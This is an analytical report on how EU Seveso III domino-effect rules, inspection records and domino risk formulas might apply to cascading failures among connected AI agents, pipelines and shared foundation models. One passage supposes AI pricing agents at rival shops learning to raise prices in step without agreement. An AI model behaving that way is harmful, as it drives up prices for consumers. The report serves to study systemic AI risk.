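# What industrial domino-effect practice suggests for cascades among interconnected AI systems

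## Industrial domino effects and connected AI systems

In industrial safety, a domino effect is an accident that triggers further accidents in other equipment or at neighbouring sites. A 2013 report for safety inspectors by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, gives the example of an explosion at one plant throwing out a fragment that pierces a tank of dangerous substance at a nearby site. Even if the two companies share no pipes, staff or contracts, and each runs its own plant well, one can suffer an accident that began at the other, and neither controls all the precautions that would prevent it.

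The European Union regulates this danger through *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), commonly known as the Seveso III Directive. It is named after the 1976 disaster at Seveso in Italy, which led European states to adopt a common policy on major industrial risks, according to Luxembourg's labour inspectorate ITM. The first version dates from 1982. The current one applies to more than 12,000 sites, mainly in the chemical and petrochemical industry, according to *The Seveso Directive 2012/18/EU* (2019), a summary by Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt.

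The directive calls such a site an establishment, meaning the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present in at least the quantities the directive lists. The operator is the person or company that runs or controls the establishment. Establishments with larger quantities are in the upper tier and have heavier duties, including a safety report on possible major accidents and the measures against them. Each member state appoints a competent authority, the public body that receives the operators' paperwork, inspects their sites and enforces the rules.

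Industry uses three practices to manage domino effects. Article 9 of the directive requires the first two. The competent authority must identify domino groups, which are establishments that can raise one another's accident risk or worsen the consequences, and operators in a group must exchange enough information for each to allow for the others' hazards in its own safety planning. The third is an engineering method that includes coupling in the risk budget. Coupling is any link through which one system's failure can reach or coincide with another's, and a risk budget is the maximum frequency of severe harm that a system, operator or group is allowed. To assess the risk from a tank, an engineer estimates the escalation probability, which is the chance that a failure next door would make the tank fail too, and adds those accidents to the ones the tank might have by itself.

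AI systems can also endanger one another. A cascade occurs when a failure in one system causes failures in others, and a domino effect is an industrial cascade. Whether the three practices would help against cascades among AI systems depends first on what those systems are and how they connect.

### Foundation models, agents and pipelines

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which companies build many different products. Large language models, which process and produce text, are the best-known kind. The company that supplies the model is its provider, and the organisation that puts it to use is the deployer. Other parties are often involved. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe an ordinary customer-service chatbot for which one organisation provides the foundation model, another hosts it, and a developer working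 for the client adds safety filters and specific knowledge.

An AI agent is a system that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and continues. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study that the Australian government commissioned from the research organisation Gradient Institute, treats this loop as what makes a system an agent. A language model that answers a question and stops is not an agent. It becomes one when software turns its output into actions, such as a web search, a file edit or a form sent to another program, and returns the outcome to it for the next step. "Plans" here means that the model produces text like that a person would write when planning. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) gives booking appointments, checking stock and drafting emails as everyday uses of agents.

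In an automated pipeline, a designer sets the order in which programs run, and each program takes the output of the one before. For example, one program might extract the details from an insurance claim, a model might sort the claim by type, and a second model might draft the reply. An agent's sequence of steps develops as it works, so it is far harder to map in advance. Many products combine pipelines and agents.

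Deliberately connected agents were still uncommon in mid-2026, at least among the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted. The main exception was coding software, where one agent starts several others to work on parts of a task. Customer-facing systems usually had one agent active at a time, which passed the whole query to the next.

### Five kinds of coupling

AI systems can affect one another, or fail together, through at least five kinds of link.

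- One system calls another. In an example that Reid and colleagues work through, an office chatbot passes a contractor's travel request to a booking agent without saying where the contractor will depart from. The booking agent fills the gap by assuming an executive who travels from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport.
- Agents exchange messages. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent settle an order for coffee, quantity 18, delivery on 03-07-2026. One of them processes this as 18 bags on 7 March and the other as 18 crates on 3 July. The message itself arrived intact.
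- Agents act on the same files or services. Two assistants that work for different employees may never exchange a word, yet both edit the same calendar or codebase, and a change by one alters what the other has to work from.
- Systems run on the same model. If a bank and an insurer build their chatbots on one foundation model, both chatbots inherit its blind spots. Reid and colleagues use the term model monoculture, and extend it to agents that share a prompt or a training history.
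- One system learns from another's output. A developer may have a large model write thousands of answers and then train a smaller, cheaper model on them. Errors in the answers can pass into the smaller model, and may outlast the larger one.

Some of these links are harder to find than others. A call normally leaves a record with both parties, so an investigator who has the logs can trace it. Two chatbots built on the same foundation model may never exchange any data, so a map of traffic would not show the link between them. Drawing up domino groups for AI would therefore require knowing what each system is built from as well as which systems it communicates with.

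### Chains, common-mode failures and feedback loops

A chain is a cascade that passes from one system to the next. The Joint Research Centre's report describes an industrial example from Belgium in 2008. A power failure at a refinery led to the collapse of its flare, the stack that burns off waste gas. Droplets of hydrocarbon escaped and left a film over the surrounding area, and an employee at a neighbouring site went to hospital with breathing problems. Two days later, a worker at a third site was changing an oxygen bottle when a small jet of fire burned his arm. Investigators thought the fire was probably caused by a deposit from the refinery on the bottle, together with the little oxygen left inside. The 2025 paper *Analysis and intelligent prediction of domino effect accidents in chemical storage tanks* defines the length of such a chain by the number of times the accident spreads.

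Neumann and Singh describe a hypothetical chain of AI systems. An employee writes to a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A third-party AI service classifies the combined text as a crisis, a language model writes its reply on that basis, and a moment of stress ends up as a formal report on file. Nothing in this chain looks like an accident while it is happening, which is an important difference from the Belgian case. People can see that a tank has burst, but a wrong classification reaches the next program in the same format as a right one. Reid and colleagues describe errors that spread unnoticed in this way, often with broader consequences at each step.

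In a common-mode failure, several systems fail together because they share a cause. Suppose several plants in an industrial park get their cooling water from one supplier. If the supply stops, they all lose cooling at once, even though no failure has spread from one plant to another. Inspectors who met in Norway in 2009 to compare practice listed utilities and their back-up among the shared services most critical to safety. Plants can also share protection. In a 2006 fire at Priolo in Italy, on a rack that carried several operators' pipelines, firefighting exhausted the capacity of the water line, so the line would have had no water for a second fire.

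The AI equivalent is a defect in a model or a set of instructions that many systems use. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can start any number of agents from one specification, so a single flaw in it appears in every agent. They see no counterpart in a workforce of people who think independently. A faulty update to a shared foundation model could make the bank's chatbot and the insurer's chatbot give the same wrong advice at the same time, even if the two companies have no dealings with each other.

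Chains and shared causes need different remedies. A blast wall between two plants can break a chain of accidents, but it does not protect against the loss of a shared water supply. Likewise, a deployer can cut the connection between two AI agents and still leave both running on the same defective model. A shared cause can also weaken a common safeguard against chains, which is to have one agent check another's work. If both run on the same model, the checker is likely to miss what the first one missed.

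A feedback loop arises when the effects of a disturbance return to its source and sustain or amplify it. In a runaway chemical reaction, the heat given off speeds up the reaction, and if the cooling cannot keep pace, the pressure may burst the vessel. Fragments can then start a chain of accidents at the plant next door. A loop can also form between two competing shops whose prices are set by AI agents. Each agent learns from its records that the other follows a price rise instead of undercutting it, so each raises its price again. Prices climb even though the agents have made no agreement and neither has malfunctioned. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe. Domino analysis is hard to apply to such a loop because it starts from an accident at one site and works outwards,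 and the pricing loop has no initial accident.

The AI literature does not use "cascade" consistently. Neumann and Singh use it for all cumulative interactions between the parts of an AI system, including those that dampen or cancel an effect. Industrial usage is closer to the narrower sense, in which one failure causes others.

### What the industrial practice takes for granted

The Seveso domino rules work, to the extent that they do, because of facts about chemical plants that nobody needed to argue for. At least four of these facts are doubtful for AI systems.

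Domino accidents spread by heat, blast and flying fragments, all of which have a limited reach. *Flammable Substances in Korea Considering the Domino Effect*, for instance, takes a blast pressure of 24 kilopascals above atmospheric as the level that damages storage tanks, and calculates how far from an exploding facility the pressure would still be that high. Anything beyond that distance is safe from the blast. This limited reach is why the directive can define a neighbouring establishment by its proximity, and why Article 9 refers to geographical position and inventories of dangerous substances. Two plants 500 kilometres apart with the same defective valve are not a domino group, even if both valves fail in the same week. Distance does not weaken a message between AI agents. Some other quantity, perhaps the number of independent checks that an error must get past, might serve the purpose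 that distance serves in industry, but it could not be measured on a map.

The directive also covers only fixed sites. It excludes pipelines between them and the transport of dangerous substances outside them by road, rail, water or air. Operators must give advance notice of significant changes in what they store, and upper-tier operators must review their safety reports at least every five years. This pace suits sites that change slowly, such as tank farms. Neumann and Singh expect agents to make AI supply chains much more changeable, since an agent may search for a service during a task and connect to the one it selects. A list of which systems can affect which could then be out of date a day after it is compiled.

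Each site has a known operator and inventory. The operator's notification to the competent authority contains the operator's name, the address, the person in charge, the substances, their quantity and physical form, and whatever the operator can find out about neighbours that might cause or worsen an accident. A single company can collect much of the same information about its own AI agents. Reid and colleagues show that this gets harder when several organisations share a platform, because each sees only its own agents. It is harder still on the open internet, where no body has the standing to issue identities to agents, and a customer's agent can turn up on a web page that the company built for people. A regulator can measure a site's ammonia by weight, but there is no agreed unit for how much danger an AI system poses to the systems around it.

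Finally, an accident takes minutes or hours to spread, which gives people time to act. A tank beside a fire usually has to heat up before it fails, and firefighters can cool it in the meantime. The inspectors at the Norwegian workshop mentioned five minutes as a good time for the first response on site. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure among AI agents can spread through a system faster than a person can step in. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents*, a commentary, makes the same argument with the example of false data fed into AI systems that control a power grid. Both arguments are based on the speed of the machines, not on measurements of a cascade. Harm can also take longer than minutes or hours to spread. The burn in Belgium came two days after the power cut, and a flaw that one model acquires from another's output might go unnoticed for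 months.

### Where writers on AI have looked instead

A brief search of preprints and the open web found no work that applies the Seveso domino rules to AI, though an obscure paper may exist. For now, applying them to AI is this report's own argument, with no known earlier study to confirm or correct it.

Writers on AI more often draw on finance and nuclear power. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, borrow the term "systemic risk" from finance, where it means the possible collapse of a whole financial system or market. They apply it to scenarios in which AI agents run an electricity grid or influence social welfare decisions. Reid and colleagues point to the circuit breakers of financial markets as a way to stop a cascade that no single operator can halt. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, consider nuclear energy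 the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries they examine, because both could cause harm too large for anyone to compensate. They also examine aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity.

These comparisons are useful, but nuclear liability mostly concerns the damage one operator's plant might do to the public, and a financial crisis spreads through debts and prices. The domino rules address a simpler situation, in which separate companies can each cause an accident at the other and no one is in charge of both.

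EU law comes closest to the language of industrial accidents. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces passages from the EU AI Act that mention major accidents and an event that could set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or field of activity. These passages concern what a powerful model might cause, not groups of systems that endanger one another.

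## The inspection record: finding domino groups and exchanging information

EU authorities have had to identify domino groups since the second Seveso Directive of 1996, and in 2009 inspectors from across Europe met to compare how they did it. Their experience is relevant to AI because identifying groups and exchanging information depend very little on chemistry, and companies in any industry may prefer to keep such information private. Chemical plants are probably the easier case, so the difficulties inspectors had there are likely to recur with AI systems.

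### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 of the European Union's directive first requires the competent authority to identify domino groups among sites of both tiers, based on their location, how close together they are and what they store. The authority works mainly from the notifications and safety reports that operators already have to submit. If these are not enough, it can ask for more information or send inspectors. It does not have to prove that an accident would spread, because the article covers places where the risk "may be increased".

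The authority holds everyone's files, while an operator knows only what it can find out about its neighbours. The authority must therefore also give the operator any information it has about the site's surroundings that the operator left out but needs for domino purposes.

Operators in an identified group must then exchange "suitable information" so that each can account for the overall hazard in its major-accident prevention policy and safety management system. The policy states the operator's aims in controlling serious hazards, and the system sets out the responsibilities and procedures for carrying it out. Upper-tier operators must also account for the overall hazard in their safety report and their internal emergency plan, which covers what people on the site do in an accident. Members of a group must cooperate in informing the public and neighbouring sites that the directive does not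 cover, and in giving information to the authority that prepares the external emergency plan, which covers the response outside the site.

Article 9 sets no distance, and no level of heat or blast, at which two sites become a group. It does not specify what makes information suitable, how often operators should exchange it, or what happens if an operator disputes its place in a group. It also does not require operators to analyse accidents together, so an operator could comply by reading its neighbour's data and revising its own documents. Each member state has to fill these gaps or leave its inspectors to do so.

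Regulation 24 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) is the British version and is more specific about who must inform whom. When the authority identifies a domino group, it must give every member the name of the operator and the full address of each establishment in the group. It must also give them any information it has about their surroundings that they have not reported themselves, including sites and developments outside the regulations. It can demand information from any operator and draw on records it holds under planning law. The operators must then cooperate in setting up arrangements for exchanging information, which suggests that the exchange is meant to be ongoing.

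Under COMAH, members of a domino group must also tell neighbours outside the rules that they are close to the group, but they only have to give them "suitable information" "in appropriate cases". A furniture warehouse next to two fuel depots might therefore know it is near a domino group without ever being told what could happen to it.

### A two-stage procedure from Italy

Marrazzo and Ricchiuti (2025), in *Criteria for the identification and management of domino effects*, propose a procedure for authorities to apply Article 9 that addresses the missing criteria. Marrazzo works at ISPRA, the environmental research institute that advises Italy's environment ministry on the Seveso rules. The procedure starts with a preliminary list of groups, which the operators examine, and ends with a definitive list.

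In the first stage, the authority treats each establishment as a possible source of accidents and takes its damage areas from the operator's safety report, notification or land-use documents. A damage area is the zone within which an accident's physical effects, such as heat or blast, would exceed a set threshold. If the damage area of one establishment reaches inside the boundary of another, the two form a preliminary group. The second establishment may also be a source, and the group grows if more areas overlap. Establishments in the same industrial park go into one preliminary group without further assessment.

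Where the documents lack the necessary data, the authority assumes that damage could reach 1,000 metres from the boundary of the source. Suppose a solvent warehouse has filed calculations showing damage up to 150 metres away, and the nearest establishment is 400 metres away. The two are not a group. If the warehouse had filed nothing usable, the authority would use 1,000 metres, and both operators would have to carry out the second stage. A rule that relied only on filed data would have left the warehouse off the list. With the default distance, missing data means more work for both operators, so the neighbour has a reason to press for the figures. Marrazzo and Ricchiuti do not derive the distance, which they call conventional and conservative, and they use it only in the first stage.

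In the second stage, the operators in a preliminary group share the information needed to determine whether an accident could spread. Each operator identifies the vulnerable equipment inside the damage area, such as tanks or pipelines with toxic or flammable contents, including temporary equipment. It estimates the chance that the heat, blast or fragments would cause that equipment to fail, using models that engineers also use in full risk calculations. It then works out how much worse the combined accident would be than the first one alone. Operators must also report any special circumstances that could let an accident spread under milder conditions than the first stage assumed.

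The operators either declare that they found no domino scenarios or list the scenarios with their frequencies, consequences and the measures against them. The authority uses these reports to identify the definitive groups. It can ask for more information later, for instance when it evaluates a safety report, when a plant or its storage changes, or when a planning procedure concerns the area.

The form of the procedure depends partly on how the law defines a domino effect. According to *The regulatory context* (Marrazzo, 2025), the 2015 Italian decree implementing the directive defines it as a sequence of causally linked major accidents at different establishments that occurs because physical effects exceed damage thresholds. COMAH defines it as the increase in risk or consequences that comes from the sites' position, proximity or inventories. Read literally, the British wording would let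 an authority group two sites without describing any particular accident. The Italian wording calls for a scenario and a numerical threshold, which takes more work but gives an operator something definite to check or contest.

The weakness is that operators supply the analysis that could take them off the list. Marrazzo and Ricchiuti expect them to rule out domino effects "responsibly", but evidence from Sweden suggests that even honest operators can disagree. Amec Foster Wheeler's *Analysis and summary of Member States' reports* (2017), a consultancy's study for the European Commission of national reports on the years 2012 to 2014, describes an industrial park in northern Sweden where three upper-tier establishments share some facilities but have different safety cultures. According to the Swedish report, one operator may identify possible interactions with several neighbours while the others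 see no domino effects. The Italian procedure would reveal such a disagreement because operators exchange information before they report, but the authority would still need enough expertise to decide who is right. Marrazzo and Ricchiuti report no results from using the procedure, so it is unknown how many preliminary groups remain after the second stage.

The procedure also misses accidents that start outside the sites, including common-mode failures, in which one event affects several plants at once. Floods, earthquakes and storms can damage several plants, cut off the electricity or cooling water they all need, and occupy the emergency services. Specialists call the resulting industrial accidents NaTech events. Marrazzo and Ricchiuti cite data showing about one major NaTech accident a year in EU countries since 1985, and at least 27 smaller events in Italy over the last 20 years. They expect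 more as the climate changes, and they acknowledge that their criteria do not yet cover NaTech events. Two plants on the same river can flood together even if neither could ever damage the other, so grouping plants by damage area would not link them.

### What inspectors reported in 2009

*Chemical Hazards Risk Management in Industrial Parks and Domino Effect Establishments* (Larsen, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of how authorities have carried out their domino duties. It reports two surveys and the Norwegian workshop where inspectors described the accidents at Priolo and in Belgium. The first survey went to the inspection authorities of every country in the EU and the European Economic Area. It received 25 replies from 20 countries, and six of the replies came from regions of the Netherlands. The second went to people coming to the workshop, which had 39 participants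 from 21 countries in November 2009. The surveys and workshop predate Seveso III, but Article 8 of the earlier directive already required authorities to identify domino groups and operators to exchange information. Because officials were describing their own systems, their answers are better evidence for the gaps they admitted than for the successes they claimed.

Fourteen countries had identified 353 groups of establishments with a possibility of domino effects. This total is a minimum, because some countries had not yet identified their groups. Two countries had identified none, and three did not know, said the question did not apply, or gave no answer. The survey also counted 282 industrial parks with Seveso establishments, but its results do not show how many of the 353 groups were in parks. The report's summary incorrectly gives 282 as the number of groups in parks, and divides it by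 353 to conclude that parks might account for around 80% of the total.

Other questions were about joint work in industrial parks, where several companies operate side by side and share infrastructure. Seventeen countries had such parks containing Seveso sites. The table gives the number of countries for each answer, though some countries skipped a question.

| Question | Yes | Sometimes, or in some regions | No |
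|---|---|---|---|
| Does the authority accept one safety report for the whole park? | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Must the sites have a joint emergency plan? | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Must they prepare a joint risk assessment? | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Must they analyse domino effects jointly? | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Do inspections look at the safety of the park as a whole? | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Does the authority assess domino effects between Seveso sites and other sites? | 7 | 4 | 6 |
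| Do inspections of a Seveso site take in neighbours outside the directive? | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Do inspectors have a checklist for domino effects? | 2 | 2 | 14 |

Most countries, then, inspected companies individually, although the duty concerned groups. One country gave the example of a site with three Seveso operators, which might have three inspection plans, each with its own schedule. This may matter less than it seems, because that country said inspectors quickly noticed poor cooperation between operators during the separate visits. No other country seems to have offered evidence either way.

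Joint safety reports were rare even in the four countries that accepted them. One had never received any. In another, they came mostly from sites that had recently split into two legal entities, or from operators with a common safety department. One country that refused them argued that the duty rests with the operator of each establishment, and that a joint report would make enforcement difficult. An authority does need to know who made a false statement in a safety report if it wants to act on it. Some countries had found a compromise. In one, operators who did not want to analyse domino effects together each had to work out how their installations could affect the others, and then compare results. This keeps each operator responsible for its own analysis and would still expose a disagreement like the one in Sweden.

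### Missing criteria and disputed designations

The greatest challenges reported in the survey included a lack of criteria for identifying the establishments that have to exchange data. Authorities found domino groups in different ways, through safety reports, site visits, permit applications, digital maps or notifications from the operators. In one country, the inspection authorities had no part in domino work. Two neighbouring plants might therefore count as a group in one country but not in another.

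One authority had written to every group it had identified about the members' legal duties. Some establishments did not accept these duties, and the authority was still working to help them "understand and accept" what the law required. The directive lets the authority decide without the operator's consent. But without a published threshold, the authority could offer these operators only its own judgement, and an operator with its own engineers may well trust their judgement more. Inspectors seem to have felt this disadvantage. The tools they said they would like included an expert institute for analysing risks and consequences, and the power to order an operator to produce an improvement plan.

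Criteria for domino groups and an authority with binding power support each other. The criteria let an operator predict whether it will be in a group and check the result. The authority can act even if the operator rejects the criteria or says its case is special. If operators formed groups only by agreement, those with the most to disclose would be the most likely to stay out. An AI company would have the same motive to deny that its agents endanger a rival's agents.

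Lithuania reported for 2012–14 that domino establishments could find it harder to communicate when they were very close together and competed commercially. Amec Foster Wheeler found that other countries had developed practical ways to help. Bulgaria and Cyprus encouraged operators to exchange information in writing, which gave inspectors a record to check. Belgium distinguished sites that could cause a domino effect from those that could suffer one, and organised meetings where the operators discussed how to reduce the hazards. France and Germany held safety exercises for domino establishments and promoted common alert systems. The Swedish park set up a safety forum, where the local authorities presented their own risk analyses. These examples show that authorities can get competitors to talk, but they come from the countries' own reports, and nobody seems to have compared accident risk before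 and after these measures.

Neighbouring sites also have to keep exchanging information after their first meeting. Inspectors at the workshop described an oxygen tank explosion that considerably damaged the surrounding sites. The tank's material had been changed to one that withstood swings in pressure less well, so even a full description exchanged before the change would have been out of date by the time of the explosion. The workshop accordingly made managing changes that affect shared risks one of its priorities for cooperation.

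### Neighbours outside the rules

A plant's most dangerous neighbour may be one that the directive does not cover. In 2008, a palm oil fire in Aarhus, Denmark, broke out next to an upper-tier establishment that stored formalin and methanol, and ended as a near miss. Accidents can also spread from a covered plant to neighbours outside the directive. The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel terminal in England destroyed or left unusable 80 of the more than 600 businesses in the park beside it. The survey called it a "quasi domino effect" when an accident spreads between a Seveso plant and one outside the directive.

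Most workshop participants said that they could do little to recognise risks at neighbouring businesses outside the Seveso III directive or to enforce better protection there. Inspection programmes gave priority to Seveso plants. Even passing on information was difficult, because the businesses differed in technical knowledge and company culture. Two countries said that their authorities could get some information through environmental, workplace safety or civil protection law, but could not demand a full picture of the risk in an industrial park. Seveso III obliges the members of a domino group to cooperate in informing neighbours that the directive does not cover. It imposes no duty on those neighbours in return, so a refinery depends on whatever it or the authority can find out about a neighbouring warehouse.

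New high-risk sites are a related difficulty. According to Larsen and colleagues, most Seveso authorities had little control over the local permits that decide where these sites go, and land-use planning seldom considered domino effects. A planning office could therefore create a domino group that the authority then had to deal with. The national reports for 2012–14 are more encouraging, as several countries said they looked for domino effects when an establishment first applied for a permit. It is hard to tell whether practice improved in five years or the two sets of officials described it differently.

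### Shared services

Inspectors at the workshop reported that the most common gap was unclear accountability for maintaining and running the installations, equipment and property that companies in a park share. Many sites once had a single operator and now belong to several companies, which may have contracted out maintenance, emergency response or other services to one another or to a third party. Pipelines that cross several operators' land were a particular concern. Inspectors proposed asking during site visits who is legally accountable for managing these pipelines safely, which should already be on file.

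One respondent warned that when a site passes from one owner to several, knowledge of the plant may be lost and an inspector may not know whether earlier findings still apply. The inspectors' list of critical shared services includes emergency response, security and access control, safety-critical maintenance, hazardous waste, and information for contractors. Several organisations similarly share responsibility for Neumann and Singh's customer-service chatbot.

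In the second survey, 17 respondents said that their country had no legal definition of an industrial park, and 16 said that no law required a legal entity to be responsible for running one. Thirteen said that a Seveso operator had no legal duty to make a contract with the park's operator about emergencies. Even so, the workshop participants generally saw no need for new definitions or special provisions, and preferred to apply the existing rules more flexibly. Perhaps this was because they had already struggled to write a definition that covered every relevant site and no others.

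Some places had put someone in charge anyway. One country described voluntary contracts, called industrial park instructions, and said the sites could not work together without them. Another had a management company, and a third had a body that included both authorities and establishments. Under the strongest arrangement, operators in areas where domino effects involved more than three sites had to produce an integrated safety study and name a legal entity, typically a consortium, to be responsible for it.

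Italy's current rules also provide for a study of this kind in areas that contain a domino group. As Marrazzo describes it, the study covers the Seveso establishments, other significant sources of risk, and the transport of dangerous substances by pipeline, road, rail and ship, even where the substances are only passing through. It can therefore include links that the directive leaves out.

### The missing count of domino groups

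The published record for the years after the survey has more on inspections and less on groups. Several countries reported to the Commission for 2012–14 that their domino arrangements were well established, and Amec Foster Wheeler write that the identity and number of domino establishments are mostly well known. The questionnaire for that period covered how countries met the objectives of the article, and the study gives no total.

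The next questionnaire, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 December 2014* (2014), did require each member state to report how many domino groups it had identified by the end of the reporting period. There were two rounds, covering mid-2015 to 2018 and 2019 to 2022. The Commission's summary of the second round, *On the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), gives no count of groups and does not mention domino effects. All 27 national reports are public, and the detailed studies of them may contain a newer total. The 353 from the 2009 survey is still the only Europe-wide figure that is easy to find.

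The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/113* (2025) drops the question about domino groups. From 1 January 2027 it replaces the questionnaire with a shorter form, which member states must first return by 30 September 2027 for the years 2023 to 2026. The new form asks how many upper-tier establishments lack a safety report, how many lack an external emergency plan and how many have not had a required inspection. Domino effects appear only as an example in an optional field for remarks. The Commission's stated aims are more accurate and comparable data and less paperwork. This has some merit, since a country that treats a whole park as one group and a country that counts each pair of plants would report very different figures for the same park. But the old figure was still useful, because a country that reported no groups, or could not say how many it had, had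 probably not looked for them.

The Commission's published figures show that inspectors are visiting sites. In 2022 the directive covered 11,059 establishments in the 27 member states. From 2019 to 2022, inspectors visited an average of 65% of upper-tier establishments at least once a year, down from 69% in the previous period, and 86% of lower-tier ones at least every three years, up from 65%. The directive allows longer intervals where an authority bases them on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. Nine countries prohibited the operation of 67 establishments whose safety measures were seriously deficient. These figures don't show whether inspectors asked about neighbouring plants, and in 2009 most countries had no checklist that would have prompted them to.

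Domino operators also have to supply information for external emergency plans. Authorities had not tested 21% of the existing external plans in the three years before the end of 2022. Countries mostly blamed the COVID-19 pandemic, but they also mentioned a lack of staff and money, and some said they had not received the information they needed for the plans. The Commission does not say who failed to provide it.

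### Accident figures and prevention

None of this shows how many accidents the domino duties have prevented. The Commission's report treats the low number of major accidents as evidence that the directive contributes significantly to safety. It counts 87 events published in the EU's accident database for 2019 to 2022, of which 62 met the criteria for a major accident and 24 were near misses. Its conclusion gives an average of 22 major accidents a year, which matches the average for all 87 events. The 62 major accidents alone average 15.5 a year. The count is also incomplete, because reports usually appear between six months and two years after an accident.

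A low number of accidents could have many causes. Amec Foster Wheeler examined nine databases from other parts of the world and could not say whether the EU was doing better, because no country outside it required similar reports using a common definition. It also found no clear trend within the EU, where about 30 major accidents a year were reported between 2000 and 2014. Both studies group accidents by year, industry, substance and harm, and do not separate out the ones that spread from one establishment to another.

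Even a separate count of accidents that spread between establishments would be hard to interpret. Sixty-two major accidents in four years among some 11,000 establishments is about one a year for every 700, and accidents that reach a second establishment must be rarer still. If exchanging information had prevented half of them, the annual totals would hardly change. Single cases do not show whether exchanging information works either. In 2001, an explosion at a fertiliser plant in an industrial park in Toulouse killed about 30 people and sent thousands to hospital, yet inspectors reported no notable domino effects. The accident record does not show whether this was due to the distance between the plants, their precautions or luck.

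## Risk calculations for chains of accidents

Accidents that spread from one site to another are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting them. Engineers calculate it from quantities they know better, such as how often pipes leak and how long a steel tank survives in a fire. This is part of quantitative risk assessment, a standard method in which they list the accidents a site could have, estimate how often each would happen and how much harm it would do, and combine the estimates. One output is individual risk, the chance per year that an accident would kill a person who stayed at a particular spot all the time.

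### The domino frequency formula

In the early 1990s, engineers treated a nearby accident as another possible cause of a tank's failure. They multiplied the frequency of the first accident by the escalation probability, then added the result to the frequency with which the tank would fail for other reasons (Necci, 2015, *Cascading events triggering industrial accidents*, doctoral thesis, University of Bologna). Suppose a plant has a major fire once in 10,000 years, and one such fire in five would destroy the tank next door. Such fires then add 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002 failures a year to the tank's total, or one in 50,000 years.

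Adding a little to each tank's failure frequency works if only one tank can fail, but it hides accidents in which several fail together. A single fire may destroy several tanks, and two clouds of gas released together can do more harm than the same two released on different days.

Cozzani, Gubinelli and colleagues (2005), in *The assessment of risk caused by domino effect*, dealt with this by working through every combination of neighbours that one accident could bring down. Their method has five steps:

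1. Estimate the frequency of the first accident, f.
2. Work out the heat, blast or flying fragments that would reach each neighbouring tank or other piece of equipment.
3. Convert this into an escalation probability, p, for each neighbour.
4. List every combination of neighbours that could fail, and calculate its frequency.
5. Estimate the consequences of each combination, weight them by the frequency, and add them to the site's total risk.

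The formula for the fourth step is:

**frequency of a combination = f × p for each neighbour that fails × (1 − p) for each neighbour that does not**

Suppose a fire has a 0.2 probability of making tank A fail and, independently, a 0.1 probability of making tank B fail. Both tanks survive 72% of such fires (0.8 × 0.9). Only A fails in 18%, only B in 8%, and both in 2%. If a fire occurs once every 10,000 years on average, A and B therefore fail together once every 500,000 years. The (1 − p) factor for each surviving tank keeps the four outcomes from overlapping, so their probabilities add up to 1.

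Each extra neighbour doubles the number of possible combinations of affected neighbours. Ten neighbours give 1,024 combinations and 20 give more than a million, so engineers usually drop any combination whose frequency falls below a chosen cut-off.

To estimate the consequences, Cozzani and his co-workers add the probabilities of death from each accident, up to a maximum of 1. If one tank's fire would kill a person at a given spot with probability 0.3 and the other tank's gas with probability 0.5, the combined probability is 0.8. Necci calls this an obvious oversimplification because it ignores how the two accidents could make each other worse, but he considers it acceptable compared with the other approximations in a risk assessment.

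### Ammonia tanks near a hydrogen pipeline

Landucci, Antonioni and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistic Assessment of Domino Effect Triggered by Fire*, applied this kind of calculation to a hydrogen pipeline about 20 metres from ten pressurised ammonia tanks. They estimated that a small leak would occur 0.00022 times a year, and assumed that the gas would ignite at once and burn as a jet aimed at the tanks. The nearest tank would be inside the flame and would fail after about 16 minutes, and the next would fail after about 25 minutes.

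Emergency crews might control the fire before a tank fails, so the engineers compared each tank's survival time with the time crews need. This gave escalation probabilities of 0.176 for the nearest tank, 0.0455 for the second and 0.0006 for the third. They multiplied the first two probabilities to get 0.008 for escalation to both tanks.

The paper's table multiplies the probabilities of the tanks that fail but leaves out the (1 − p) terms for those that don't. Its figure of 0.176 for the nearest tank therefore includes cases in which the second tank also fails. The probability that only the nearest tank fails should be about 0.168. The table also omits two pairs of tanks that are above the paper's cut-off. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty in the probabilities, but they show how easy it is to make mistakes when listing combinations, even with only four tanks in range.

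Including the ammonia tanks in the calculation barely changed the zone of highest risk. But it extended the area where individual risk was at least one in ten million a year to about 300 metres from the pipeline, and that area included numerous other facilities. Much of the added risk therefore fell on people who had nothing to do with the pipeline.

Engineers simplify the calculation by treating each neighbour's failure as independent of the others and by stopping after one step, which leaves out any third tank destroyed by the failure of a second. Necci considers independence reasonable for the first step. It is less reasonable once several tanks are burning, because their combined heat can destroy a tank that would have survived any one of the fires. *Study on Dynamic Probability and Quantitative Risk Calculation Method of Domino Accident* (2022) presents a way to calculate that combined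 effect.

### An example with five AI operators

Analysts can apply the same formula to AI systems if they have the numbers. As an example with invented numbers, suppose five companies each operate an AI agent, and the agents act on one another's messages. Each agent has a severe failure of its own once in 1,000 years, or 0.001 times a year. Whenever one fails, each of the other four has a 0.1 probability of failing as a result, and the failure spreads no further.

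Each operator now has its own 0.001 failures a year, plus 0.0001 from each of its four neighbours, for a total of 0.0014. If its risk budget is 0.001, it is 40% over, even though its own system is no worse. If all five operators make the same cut, each must reduce its own failures to 0.001 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.00071 a year, to meet the budget. That is one failure in 1,400 years instead of one in 1,000.

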